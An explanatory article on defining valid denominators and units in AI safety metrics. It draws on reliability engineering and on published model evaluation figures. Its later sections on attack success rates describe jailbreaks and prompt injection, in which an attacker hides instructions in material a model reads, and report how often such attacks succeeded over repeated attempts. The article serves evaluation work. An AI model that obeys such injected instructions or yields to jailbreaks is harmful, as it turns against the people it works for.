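# Defining valid interactions and denominators in AI safety metrics

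## What a safety rate is and what "valid" means

A safety rate is a fraction that expresses how often an AI system behaves safely, or how often it does harm. The number on top, the numerator, counts the safe events or the harmful ones. The number below, the denominator, counts all the events that the measurement takes in. The harmful-output rate is the form with harm on top:

harmful-output rate = harmful events / valid events

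The harmful-output rate is one minus the share of valid outputs that are safe. A chatbot that gave 5 harmful answers among 10,000 valid ones has a harmful-output rate of 0.05%, and 99.95% of its valid answers were safe.

An interaction is valid if the metric's written rule admits it to the denominator, and the valid set is all the valid interactions in one measurement. Validity doesn't depend on whether a request is acceptable. A request for help with a poisoning is valid if the rule admits it, while a polite question about the weather is not valid if the rule covers only medical advice. Excluding an interaction removes it from the denominator and, if it was harmful, from the numerator too, so whoever writes the rule decides which harms can count.

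### The ratio of good to valid events

The vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering, a branch of software operations that grew up at Google and whose practitioners keep large online services running. They express the health of a service as a service level indicator (SLI), usually a percentage. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's first book on the subject, contains the idea of validity without the word: it describes availability as the fraction of "well-formed requests that succeed". The formula in its present form appears in O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs*, part of a report on which the publisher worked with Google:

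SLI = (good events / valid events) × 100%

Ewerlöf (2023), in *Service Level Indicators*, credits Google with the approach and gives a typical example. A service receives 1,000,300 requests in a month and answers 992,300 of them in under two seconds. If "good" means an answer within two seconds, the indicator is 99.2%.

Engineers prefer the percentage to a plain count of failures mainly because traffic changes. Three thousand failed requests in four weeks would be a disaster for a service that received 30,000 requests, but a minor problem for one that received 3 million. Ewerlöf's *Time based vs Event based SLIs* points out that an event-based indicator adjusts to the load automatically. The percentage also always runs from 0%, when nothing works, to 100%, when everything does, which makes it easy to set a target. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of a later handbook, turns the target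 into an "error budget", the number of failures a service can have and still meet the target. With a target of 99.9% and 3 million requests over four weeks, the budget is 3,000 errors, so a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half of it. Google Cloud describes the same percentage as the share of promises to users that the service kept.

### Valid and total

Many engineers write "total" where they mean "valid", and *Implementing SLOs* divides good events by total events. The two counts are the same when every event belongs in the measurement, but they differ when some events do not. For example, if a program sends the server garbled text and the server rightly rejects it, that malformed request counts toward the total but is not valid.

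Suppose a server receives 1,000 requests. It rejects 100 as malformed, and 9 others fail because the server breaks down. Google's engineers have described at least three ways to count these.

- In the worked example in *Implementing SLOs*, only server errors are failures and every other response is a success. That makes 991 good events out of 1,000, or 99.1%.
- The older definition admits only well-formed requests, so the 100 malformed ones leave the fraction altogether. That makes 891 out of 900, or 99.0%.
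- Alex Bramley, a reliability engineer at Google, explained the ratio on the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering as successful responses divided by all responses. Taken literally, this counts the rejected requests as failures and gives 891 out of 1,000, or 89.1%.

The server did the same work in each case. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the treatment of events that no one would consider proper requests.

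Monitoring software can explicitly label the events that a rate should exclude. Honeycomb's *Create a Service Level Indicator (SLI)*, the instructions for one such product, describes three labels: true for a good event, false for a bad one, and null for an event to which the indicator does not apply. In its example, a home page should load in under 100 milliseconds. A request for that page is true if it takes 80 milliseconds and false if it takes 300. A request for any other page is null, regardless of how long it takes. Null events are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so they do not count as passes.

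### Why engineers narrow the valid set

Ewerlöf gives two reasons for not counting every event as valid. The first is focus. A team that wants to speed up its service learns more from the response times of real calls than from an average that includes health checks, which automatically test whether a server is running. The second is responsibility. A team should answer only for what it controls, not for the failures of an outside service it depends on.

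Hilton and Aknin (2019), in *Tune up your SLI metrics*, give an example of the first reason. Customers use a service throughout the day, and an internal program sends it a burst of queries every day or every hour. Many queries in the burst fail, but this does little harm because the program can try again later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers send 90,000 queries, of which 90 fail, and the program sends 10,000, of which 1,000 fail. The failure rate over all queries is 1.09%. If the customers' failures double to 180, the overall rate rises only to 1.18%, which an engineer could easily overlook. The rate over customers' queries alone rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Hilton and Aknin therefore recommend excluding the program's queries from the indicator and looking for a separate one to cover them, such as the percentage of financial reports that appear by their due date.

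Engineers also narrow an indicator to a user journey, a sequence of steps a user takes towards one goal. Google's examples for an online shop are searching for a product, adding it to a cart and completing the purchase.

Both reasons can excuse too many failures, and O'Reilly advises keeping exclusions few. Ewerlöf first offers uptime outside maintenance windows as a well-chosen indicator, but later advises against excluding planned maintenance because people who turn up during it still get poor service. The test of control is also hard to apply. Ewerlöf describes a team that could not repair its website for a few hours because GitHub Actions, the outside tool it used to release new code, was down at the same time. The team did not control GitHub's availability, but it had chosen to depend on GitHub. Ewerlöf would also count only calls from logged-in users, so that attacks do not count against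 the team. That exclusion is far harder to defend when the metric should also measure misuse.

### From failed requests to harmful outputs

Web engineers can easily count good events because every server response carries a three-digit status code that a program can read. In *5xx Server Error*, a section of the standard for web traffic, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) assign codes beginning with 5 to cases in which the server has detected its own error or cannot carry out the request. They assign codes beginning with 4 to cases in which the client, the program that sent the request, seems to be at fault. The code therefore shows whether a request failed and, roughly, whether the client or the server was at fault.

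A harmful answer from a language model does not come with an error code. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a conference talk, Griffith and Furino (2025), two engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg, apply the ratio of good to valid events to a service that runs language models. Their target is 99.9%, and they count a call as good if it returns anything other than a 5xx code. This is a sensible way to measure whether the service responds, but it also counts a response with clear and complete instructions for building a bomb as good. In its first book on reliability, Google had already told engineers to track whether answers are correct, but added that meeting that standard is usually not their job.

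A grader, which may be a person or another model, therefore has to read the output and judge it. In an example from the software company Pydantic, a run of an AI system counts as good when the grader's score is 0.8 or higher. The division is the same as for web requests, but the result now depends on how accurate the grader is and where the developer set the cut-off.

Two Google employees who work on the safety of the company's Gemini AI models discussed the problem in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of Google's podcast on reliability engineering. Ferreira had spent years on search ranking, where the interaction between user and product was well defined. Ferreira said that interaction with a language model is "open-ended and unbounded", and that the definition of safety becomes "squishy". A model that flatters its users might have a safety problem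 or a quality problem, and the staff have to decide which. Barnes added that the possible inputs and outputs are infinite, and that even someone reading the logs may lack context from the user's earlier sessions. For the filters that block harmful content, Barnes recommended checking samples by hand to find the true positive rate (the share of harmful items that the filter catches) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that it blocks). A grader needs the same check because its mistakes change the numerator.

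Open-ended input also makes the denominator harder to define. An engineer can limit an indicator to the home page because the log records the page's address. But no log field records whether a conversation concerned a medical emergency or whether the user was trying to trick the model. Limiting an indicator to such conversations requires a separate grader to identify them, and that grader will also make mistakes.

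### Counts without a denominator

Outside the companies that run AI systems, the denominator is often missing. Public databases collect reports of harm from AI but don't record how much people used the systems. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls a numerator on its own "uninterpretable". If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled, and each explanation calls for a different policy.

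A denominator would directly test whether reported harms rose because use rose. If both double, the rate stays the same. If the rate doubles, that could equally mean that the system got worse or that the public became more watchful, and only evidence on how people find and report harm would distinguish the two.

Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one field of AI where the problem largely does not arise. Regulators know how many crashes occur and how many miles are driven, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies and years. Hiring is more typical. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, which is the denominator a discrimination rate would need.

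In healthcare the difficulty is one of choice as well as missing data. Santoro describes three candidates for the denominator:

- *The model inference*, meaning every output that an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds.
- *The AI-assisted clinical decision*, meaning every documented case in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if their electronic records marked them, which most do not.
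- *The patient encounter involving AI*, meaning every encounter in which a system is active in any capacity. This is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

Santoro gives no figures, but an invented example shows how much the choice of denominator changes the rate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 encounters involving AI, with 300 inferences and 4 assisted decisions in each, and 12 patients come to harm. The rate is 4 per 100,000 inferences, 300 per 100,000 decisions or 1,200 per 100,000 encounters. All of these are correct, and the largest is 300 times the smallest. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible, and that even a clean rate per decision could not show that AI caused the harm. Researchers would have to compare assisted with unassisted care to show that.

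### An example log

A company that runs a chatbot can usually count its own conversations, so it has the denominators that Santoro's regulators lack and mainly has to choose among them. In an invented one-week log, a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations with five user messages each, or 5,000,000 user messages. Most conversations are ordinary, such as requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. A small share touch on sensitive subjects, such as drug doses or suicide, and a very small share are deliberate attempts to obtain forbidden content.

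| Kind of conversation | Conversations | Harmful conversations | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 970,000 | 97 | 10 |
| Sensitive subject | 28,000 | 140 | 500 |
| Deliberate attempt | 2,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 337 | 33.7 |

In this hypothetical log, each harmful conversation contains exactly one harmful message, a reply from the chatbot. A grader has read the whole log and made no mistakes, although no real company has grading this complete and accurate.

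If the rule admits every conversation, the harmful-output rate is 337 divided by 1,000,000, which is 0.0337% or 33.7 per 100,000, and 99.9663% of conversations are safe. Ordinary conversations make up 97% of the traffic but 29% of the harmful cases, while deliberate attempts make up 0.2% of the traffic but 30% of the harmful cases. A rule that admits only some rows of the table can therefore produce a very different rate for the same week.

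The error budget works the same way here. With a target of 99.95% safe conversations, the company could have 500 harmful ones in the week and still meet it, so the 337 would use up about two thirds of the budget. If twice as many people used the chatbot the following week, in the same ways and with the same results, the number of harmful conversations would rise to 674. The rate would still be 33.7 per 100,000 and the budget would double to 1,000, but the chatbot would look twice as dangerous to anyone who saw only the count.

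## Deciding which question the rate must answer

The example log gives at least four correct harmful-output rates for the same week: 0.01% of ordinary conversations, 0.5% of those on sensitive subjects, 5% of deliberate attempts and 0.0337% of all conversations. Before counting anything, whoever defines the metric has to state its target quantity, the true rate in a stated population that the measurement should estimate. A question like "How safe is the chatbot?" does not specify one. An example of a target quantity is the share of all conversations with the released chatbot in a given week that contain a reply breaking the company's policy. Stating it this way already determines much of what belongs in the denominator.

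### Real use, hard cases and deliberate attack

Most safety rates address one of three questions:

- *How often does harm occur in real use?* The valid set is all production traffic (the real use of a released system) or a random sample of it. It includes every row of the example log.
- *How does the system handle hard cases?* The valid set consists of requests that someone chose because a system could easily get them wrong, such as a conversation that only hints at suicide.
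- *How well does the system withstand deliberate attack?* The valid set consists of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

A single system can have very different rates depending on which question is asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared rates on hard cases and in production for several of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The hard cases were OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which a model misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed depictions of violence on 16.9% of these prompts but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 production replies, so the rate on hard cases was about 1,200 times as high.

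The rate on a hard test and the rate in real use can move in different directions from one model to the next, so the first is not simply a scaled-up version of the second.

| Harm | Models | Per 100,000 replies in production | On challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depictions of violence | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 11.4 to 13.7 | 9.1% to 16.9% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
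| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 13.2 to 11.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.0% to 0.0% |

Help with violent wrongdoing became rarer in production but more common on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but gave such help in 11.4 of every 100,000 production replies. Extremist content rose more than fivefold in production but did not increase on the hard prompts, although the earlier production figure is based on only one or two cases. In 27 such comparisons, the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in production 16 times.

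One likely reason is that the prompts were collected from the failures of earlier models, while a new model can fail on requests that nobody collected. Users also change. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

Deliberate attacks also need their own rate, because they are not always the harsher test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 28% of the hard prompts about non-violent crime. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts on a similar subject, the figure was 7.4%. A good score against known jailbreaks therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on difficult requests from real users. Because the prompts differed, the gap doesn't prove that jailbreaks make a model safer.

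### How the rates combine

A simple formula connects the rate for all traffic to the rates for its parts. If the valid set divides into types of request that do not overlap, then

overall rate = (share of type 1 × rate within type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate within type 2) + …

where the shares add up to 1. For the example log, this gives

(0.97 × 0.01%) + (0.028 × 0.5%) + (0.002 × 5%) = 0.0097% + 0.0140% + 0.0100% = 0.0337%

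The overall rate therefore changes when either the system or its users change. If deliberate attempts grow from 0.2% to 1% of conversations and the share of ordinary ones falls by the same amount, the overall rate more than doubles, to 0.0736%, even though the chatbot handles each type of request as before. If engineers instead halve the harmful-output rate on deliberate attempts, the overall rate falls by only 15%, to 0.0287%.

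In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. To make test results more informative, they likewise propose multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests in the same category.

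For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, failed to refuse 19.4% of test prompts about sexual content and 15.2% of those about violence or extremism. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, sexual content made up 5.93% of requests and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by the category's share of requests gives 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism. The estimated exposure to sexual content is therefore almost ten times as high, even though the failure rates are similar.

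The weak point of this calculation is the rate within each type, which must be measured on requests like those users send. Test prompts are often much harder. If an analyst replaced the example log's 0.5% rate for sensitive subjects with 20% from a hard test, the overall rate would be 0.58%, about 17 times the true figure. Yu and colleagues also count every non-refusal as a failure, though some may be harmless. They present their figures to show that prevalence matters, not as precise estimates of risk.

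### Matching the rate to the decision

**Release.** A developer deciding whether to release a model needs results on hard cases and attacks, because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a sample of normal traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses challenging prompts for launch decisions. The company has also begun to forecast how often behaviors will occur in production by replaying recent conversations through the unreleased model, but this can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the example log, a harm at that rate would occur 25 times a week.

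One safety report can address all three questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for challenging prompts, jailbreaks, and a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

After release, the production rate becomes the main measure for monitoring, preferably alongside the rate for each type of request, so that staff can tell a change in the system from a change in its users. Results on a hard test can differ from those in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with the previous version. On hard conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the safety score fell from 81.2% to 78.5%, but in early measurements on live traffic the new model did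 better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI describes the hard conversations as close to a worst case, typically very long and containing bad replies from earlier models. A model could plausibly become worse at recovering from such conversations while starting fewer of them.

**Comparing developers.** Production rates are a poor basis for ranking companies because their users differ. Suppose a second chatbot is exactly as safe as the one in the example log on every type of request, but its audience is more medical, so 10% of its conversations are on sensitive subjects instead of 2.8%. Its overall rate would be 0.069%, about twice as high. A fair comparison has to give both systems the same requests or weight both companies' per-type rates by the same traffic shares. Williams and colleagues suggest using public chat data for outside comparisons. When they replayed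 100,000 WildChat conversations with OpenAI's models, the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in production 63.9% of the time, better than chance but far from reliable.

The overall rate is an average over all users, and few individuals' own risk matches it. Someone who has 520 ordinary conversations a year with the example chatbot should expect about 0.05 harmful ones. For someone who has the same number of conversations, but a tenth of them about drug doses or another sensitive subject, the expected number is about 0.31, six times as high. The overall rate would give 0.18 for both people.

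### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what a target quantity has to specify. They write mainly about attack success rates, the usual measure of how often jailbreaks work, but argue that the same reasoning applies to other tests of AI systems. The definition has three parts:

- *A success criterion*, which determines exactly which outputs count. For a safety rate, this is the definition of a harmful output.
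- *A distribution of requests*, which determines what kinds of request the rate covers and how common each is.
- *Conditions*, which cover everything else that affects the result, such as the system's settings and the attacker's information and resources.

The measured rate only estimates the target quantity, because a grader stands in for the success criterion and a finite list of prompts stands in for the distribution. The test conditions are also easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI ran the challenging prompts for GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards that surround the model in the product, so the scores describe the model alone.

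Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the target quantities to be comparable. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure its target.

They explain coherence with a medical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on a new one survive for three years. If the researchers had compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one, nobody would accept the result, because more patients survive two years than three under any treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of patients survive two years and 40% survive three on either treatment. The new treatment would appear 15 percentage points better even though the two are equally effective. Enrolling more patients would make this false difference statistically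 significant without removing it.

Such mismatches occur in AI research. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries at each request and the other method only one. A mismatched comparison can still support a conclusion if the mismatch works against the option that scores higher. If three-year survival on one treatment exceeded two-year survival on the other, the first would be better at keeping patients alive for three years, because survival on the second can't rise between the second and third years.

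Even when the target quantities match, the measurements can fail. The prompts may not represent the intended requests, as when a set of "harmful" prompts includes many harmless ones. The grader may also make different mistakes on different systems. Given the grader's true and false positive rates, the expected result is

measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

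In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both produce harmful outputs 50% of the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader catches 76% of harmful outputs and flags 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90% and flags 30% from the second. A developer who reports only the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

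### OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations

Even one company's results for a single update can be hard to compare. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, it reported the improvement in three ways in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI counted a response as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's guidelines.

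| Subject | Fewer undesired responses in production | Fewer in clinicians' ratings | Compliance on automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% |

The columns use different scales. On the automated mental health test, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The mental health results are therefore 65%, 39% and 89%.

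The production figure and the automated test share a baseline, the version of GPT-5 from August 15, so the gap between 65% and 89% must come from what OpenAI measured and how. The production figure covers challenging mental health conversations that arose in real use. For the automated test, OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. This selection favors any new model to some extent, because a model that failed just as often overall, but on different conversations, would still score better on its predecessor's failures. For self-harm, however, the automated test shows a reduction of 61%, slightly smaller than the one in production, where OpenAI had also added other safeguards.

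The clinicians' 39% differs from the production figure in its baseline and grader as well as its valid set. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, and judged the responses themselves. The baseline alone could explain the gap. Suppose GPT-4o gave undesired responses in 20% of some set of conversations, the August version of GPT-5 in 35% and the new model in 12.2%. The new model would then have 39% fewer than GPT-4o and 65% fewer than the August version, even with the same conversations and grader. To separate the effects, OpenAI would also have had to publish clinicians' ratings of the August version.

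OpenAI also did not give a starting rate for the production percentages, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Either change would have little effect on a rate for all traffic, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A model's score can change between reports even when the label stays the same. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October addendum and 68.8% in the GPT-5.1 addendum, published 16 days later. OpenAI had said that the new tests might evolve. It advises against directly comparing scores in the GPT-6 Astra card with those from earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

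## Choosing the unit: message, conversation, user, attempt or task

The unit of a safety rate is whatever counts as one event. For a chatbot, it is usually a message, a conversation or a user. In tests with deliberate attacks, it may be a single attempt or the goal behind a series of attempts, and for systems that do work for a user, it may be a whole task. Suppose that in the example log, 500,000 people used the chatbot during the week and had two conversations each.

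| Unit | Valid events | Harmful events | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 5,000,000 | 337 | 6.74 |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 337 | 33.7 |
| User | 500,000 | up to 337 | up to 67.4 |

The rate per user is 67.4 only if each of the 337 harmful conversations involved a different user. If they were concentrated among as few users as possible, 169 users had at least one, and the rate is 33.8. The company therefore has to know which user had each conversation to report a rate per user.

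### Messages and conversations

A rate per message suits harms that a single reply can cause, such as stating a dangerous dose of a drug. It can miss harm that is visible only across several messages. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation. A grader that reads these messages one at a time may pass every reply.

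The grader can use text beyond the unit being counted. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified individual messages by subject and purpose, but its classifiers also read part of the preceding conversation.

A rate per conversation captures harm that builds up, but it gives a conversation with one bad reply the same weight as one with fifty. It also depends on how long people talk. If users of the example chatbot sent ten messages per conversation instead of five, and the rate per message stayed the same, the rate per conversation would double to about 67 per 100,000.

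OpenAI grades only the last reply of a conversation in its standard tests, but in its simulated conversations about mental health it grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. A conversation of 20 replies in which only the eighth breaks the policy would pass if only the last reply counted, score 95% if every reply counted equally, and fail if one bad reply were enough to fail the conversation.

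The same model can also perform differently on single messages and longer exchanges. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it performed about as well as the earlier Mythos 5.

Sampling can unintentionally change the unit. For their main sample, Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. Unless the analyst corrects for length, this method underrepresents messages from long conversations. Suppose a log has 900 conversations of 2 messages and 100 conversations of 50 messages, and the only harmful messages are 1% of those in the long conversations. Then 50 of the log's 6,800 messages are harmful, or 0.74%, but a sample of one message per conversation would give an expected rate of only 0.1%. The error would be largest for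 harms that develop over long conversations.

Chatterji and colleagues also drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One weights users in proportion to the number of messages they sent. The other includes at most six messages per user, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the result.

### Users

A rate per user shows what share of users a problem affects. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates per user and per message for three kinds of distress. These estimates describe what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT answered badly, but the choice of unit affects both kinds of measurement in the same way.

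| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

The absolute numbers of users come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* multiplied the message percentages by 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji and colleagues give that total for July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. If messages had grown in proportion to users by October, there would be about 10.3 million weekly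 messages for suicide and 2.1 million for psychosis or mania.

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages may be about something else. In July the average user sent about 26 messages a week. For psychosis or mania, the share of messages is one seventh of the share of users, so these users sent roughly four messages with possible signs each, on average. This estimate is uncertain because of rounding. A published figure of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which would mean between two and six messages per user.

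The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. It counted users only if their conversations contained explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Some of the 9 million messages may therefore come from people outside the 1.2 million. Under the broader definition, the share of users would probably be higher than 0.15%, and the gap between the two rates would be wider than a factor of three.

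Adding up users across groups can also count the same person more than once. Gizmodo added the three groups and got nearly three million people, but OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of distress, so the estimates imply a lower total. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases, and false alarms can greatly inflate rates this low.

A rate per user also needs a time period. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the monthly share would still be about 0.15%. If they were different people each week, the monthly share would approach 0.6%. A rate per message doesn't tend to grow in this way, because a longer period adds messages to both the numerator and the denominator.

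### The chance of at least one harmful output

A user may want to know how likely they are to encounter any harm over a year. Suppose each interaction has a probability *p* of being harmful, and that one interaction has no influence on the next. The chance that a single interaction is safe is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of *n* interactions are safe is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one harmful interaction is whatever remains:

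chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A user of the example chatbot who has two conversations a week has about 100 a year. At the log's rate of 0.0337% per conversation, the chance of at least one harmful conversation is 1 − 0.999663^100, or about 3.3%. While the result is small, multiplying the number of conversations by the rate gives nearly the same answer, 3.37%. For larger numbers, this shortcut overstates the chance. For 1,000 conversations it gives 33.7%, but the formula gives 28.6%, because the shortcut counts people with more than one harmful conversation more than once.

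The formula assumes that every user faces the same risk. In practice, harm is concentrated among certain users, because some often discuss sensitive subjects and a few repeatedly try to obtain forbidden content. In the extreme case, each user has only one kind of conversation, with the kinds in the same proportions as in the example log.

| Kind of user | Share of users | Chance of at least one harmful conversation in 100 |
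|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 97% | 1.0% |
| Sensitive subjects only | 2.8% | 39.4% |
| Deliberate attempts only | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| All users | 100% | 2.3% |

The overall rate per conversation is still 0.0337%, but only 2.3% of users have a harmful conversation during the year, instead of 3.3%. Clustering lowers the share of people affected because a user's second harmful conversation adds to the count of harms but not to the count of people. When users differ in risk, the formula overestimates the share for the whole population, but its 3.3% is far too low for people who mostly discuss sensitive subjects.

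A company that has linked conversations to accounts can directly count the accounts with at least one harmful conversation. If it publishes only a rate per conversation, outsiders can calculate an upper limit on the share of users affected, but they cannot tell how far below it the real share is.

### Attempts and goals

The term "attack success rate" can refer to two fractions. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-goal rate is the share of all goals that an attacker achieves at least once, where a goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants the model to fulfil. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that research papers usually report the per-goal rate, despite the name.

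Suppose testers pursue 100 goals with 50 attempts each and succeed in 100 of the 5,000 attempts. The per-attempt rate is 2%, but the per-goal rate is 80% if the successes are spread over 80 goals and 2% if they all concern the same two goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a mismatched comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2. One method had 392 tries and a success rate of 0.89, while the other had one try and a success rate of 0.31. The 392 tries were 8 responses under each of 49 settings, from which a scoring model picked one for the final judgment. A prompt that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98), so the gap between the two rates doesn't show which method is more effective. Giving both methods 392 tries would make a fairer comparison.

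Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often plain prompts succeed when they are repeated without any attack method. An earlier study had put 160 plain prompts to a smaller version of Llama 2 once each and reported a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues generated 50 responses to each prompt, at a setting that made the responses more varied, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had scored 0.88 with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The comparison is approximate because the graders were not identical. Some of the prompts were also harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% is not the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfilled. The result is still a good reason to compare any new attack method with simple repetition over the same number of tries.

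The per-goal rate also depends on how success is distributed among the goals. In another experiment, with 100 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's output more random. Two hypothetical extremes show how this can happen. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% whether each prompt gets one try or 49. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the single-try rate is also 20%, but nearly all the prompts succeed at least once in 49 tries.

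Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same clustering effect. The test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. VentureBeat reports that, in one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would pass 78.6% after only eight attempts and be almost exactly 100% after 200. Some of the attacks probably worked quickly while others hardly ever worked. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

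OpenAI uses both kinds of rate for GPT-6 Astra. For a fixed list of known jailbreaks, it reports the share of attacks that the model refused. For attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, it reports a worst-case score, in which the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would score 99% for one attempt but about 37% for 100. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could lower the score further, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

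OpenAI reports that, in an outside test of prompt injection, attacks on GPT-6 Astra had an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, the rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. Because success probably clusters in certain scenarios, the true averages per attempt are likely higher.

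A per-goal rate is better when one success is enough to cause serious harm, as with instructions for a weapon. The number of attempts should then reflect how many a real attacker could make before running out of time or losing access. A per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating how often a particular safeguard fails. Neither rate can be interpreted unless the developer also reports how many attempts each goal received.

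### Tool calls, tasks and sessions

An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending an email. The smallest unit for measuring its behavior is usually the tool call, a single use of one tool. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. It counted tool calls because it has no reliable way to link customers' requests into sessions.

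A sample of tool calls gives more weight to agents that take many steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose one customer runs 10 tasks with 1,000 tool calls each and another runs 1,000 tasks with 10 calls each. Each customer accounts for half of the tool calls, but the second runs 99% of the tasks.

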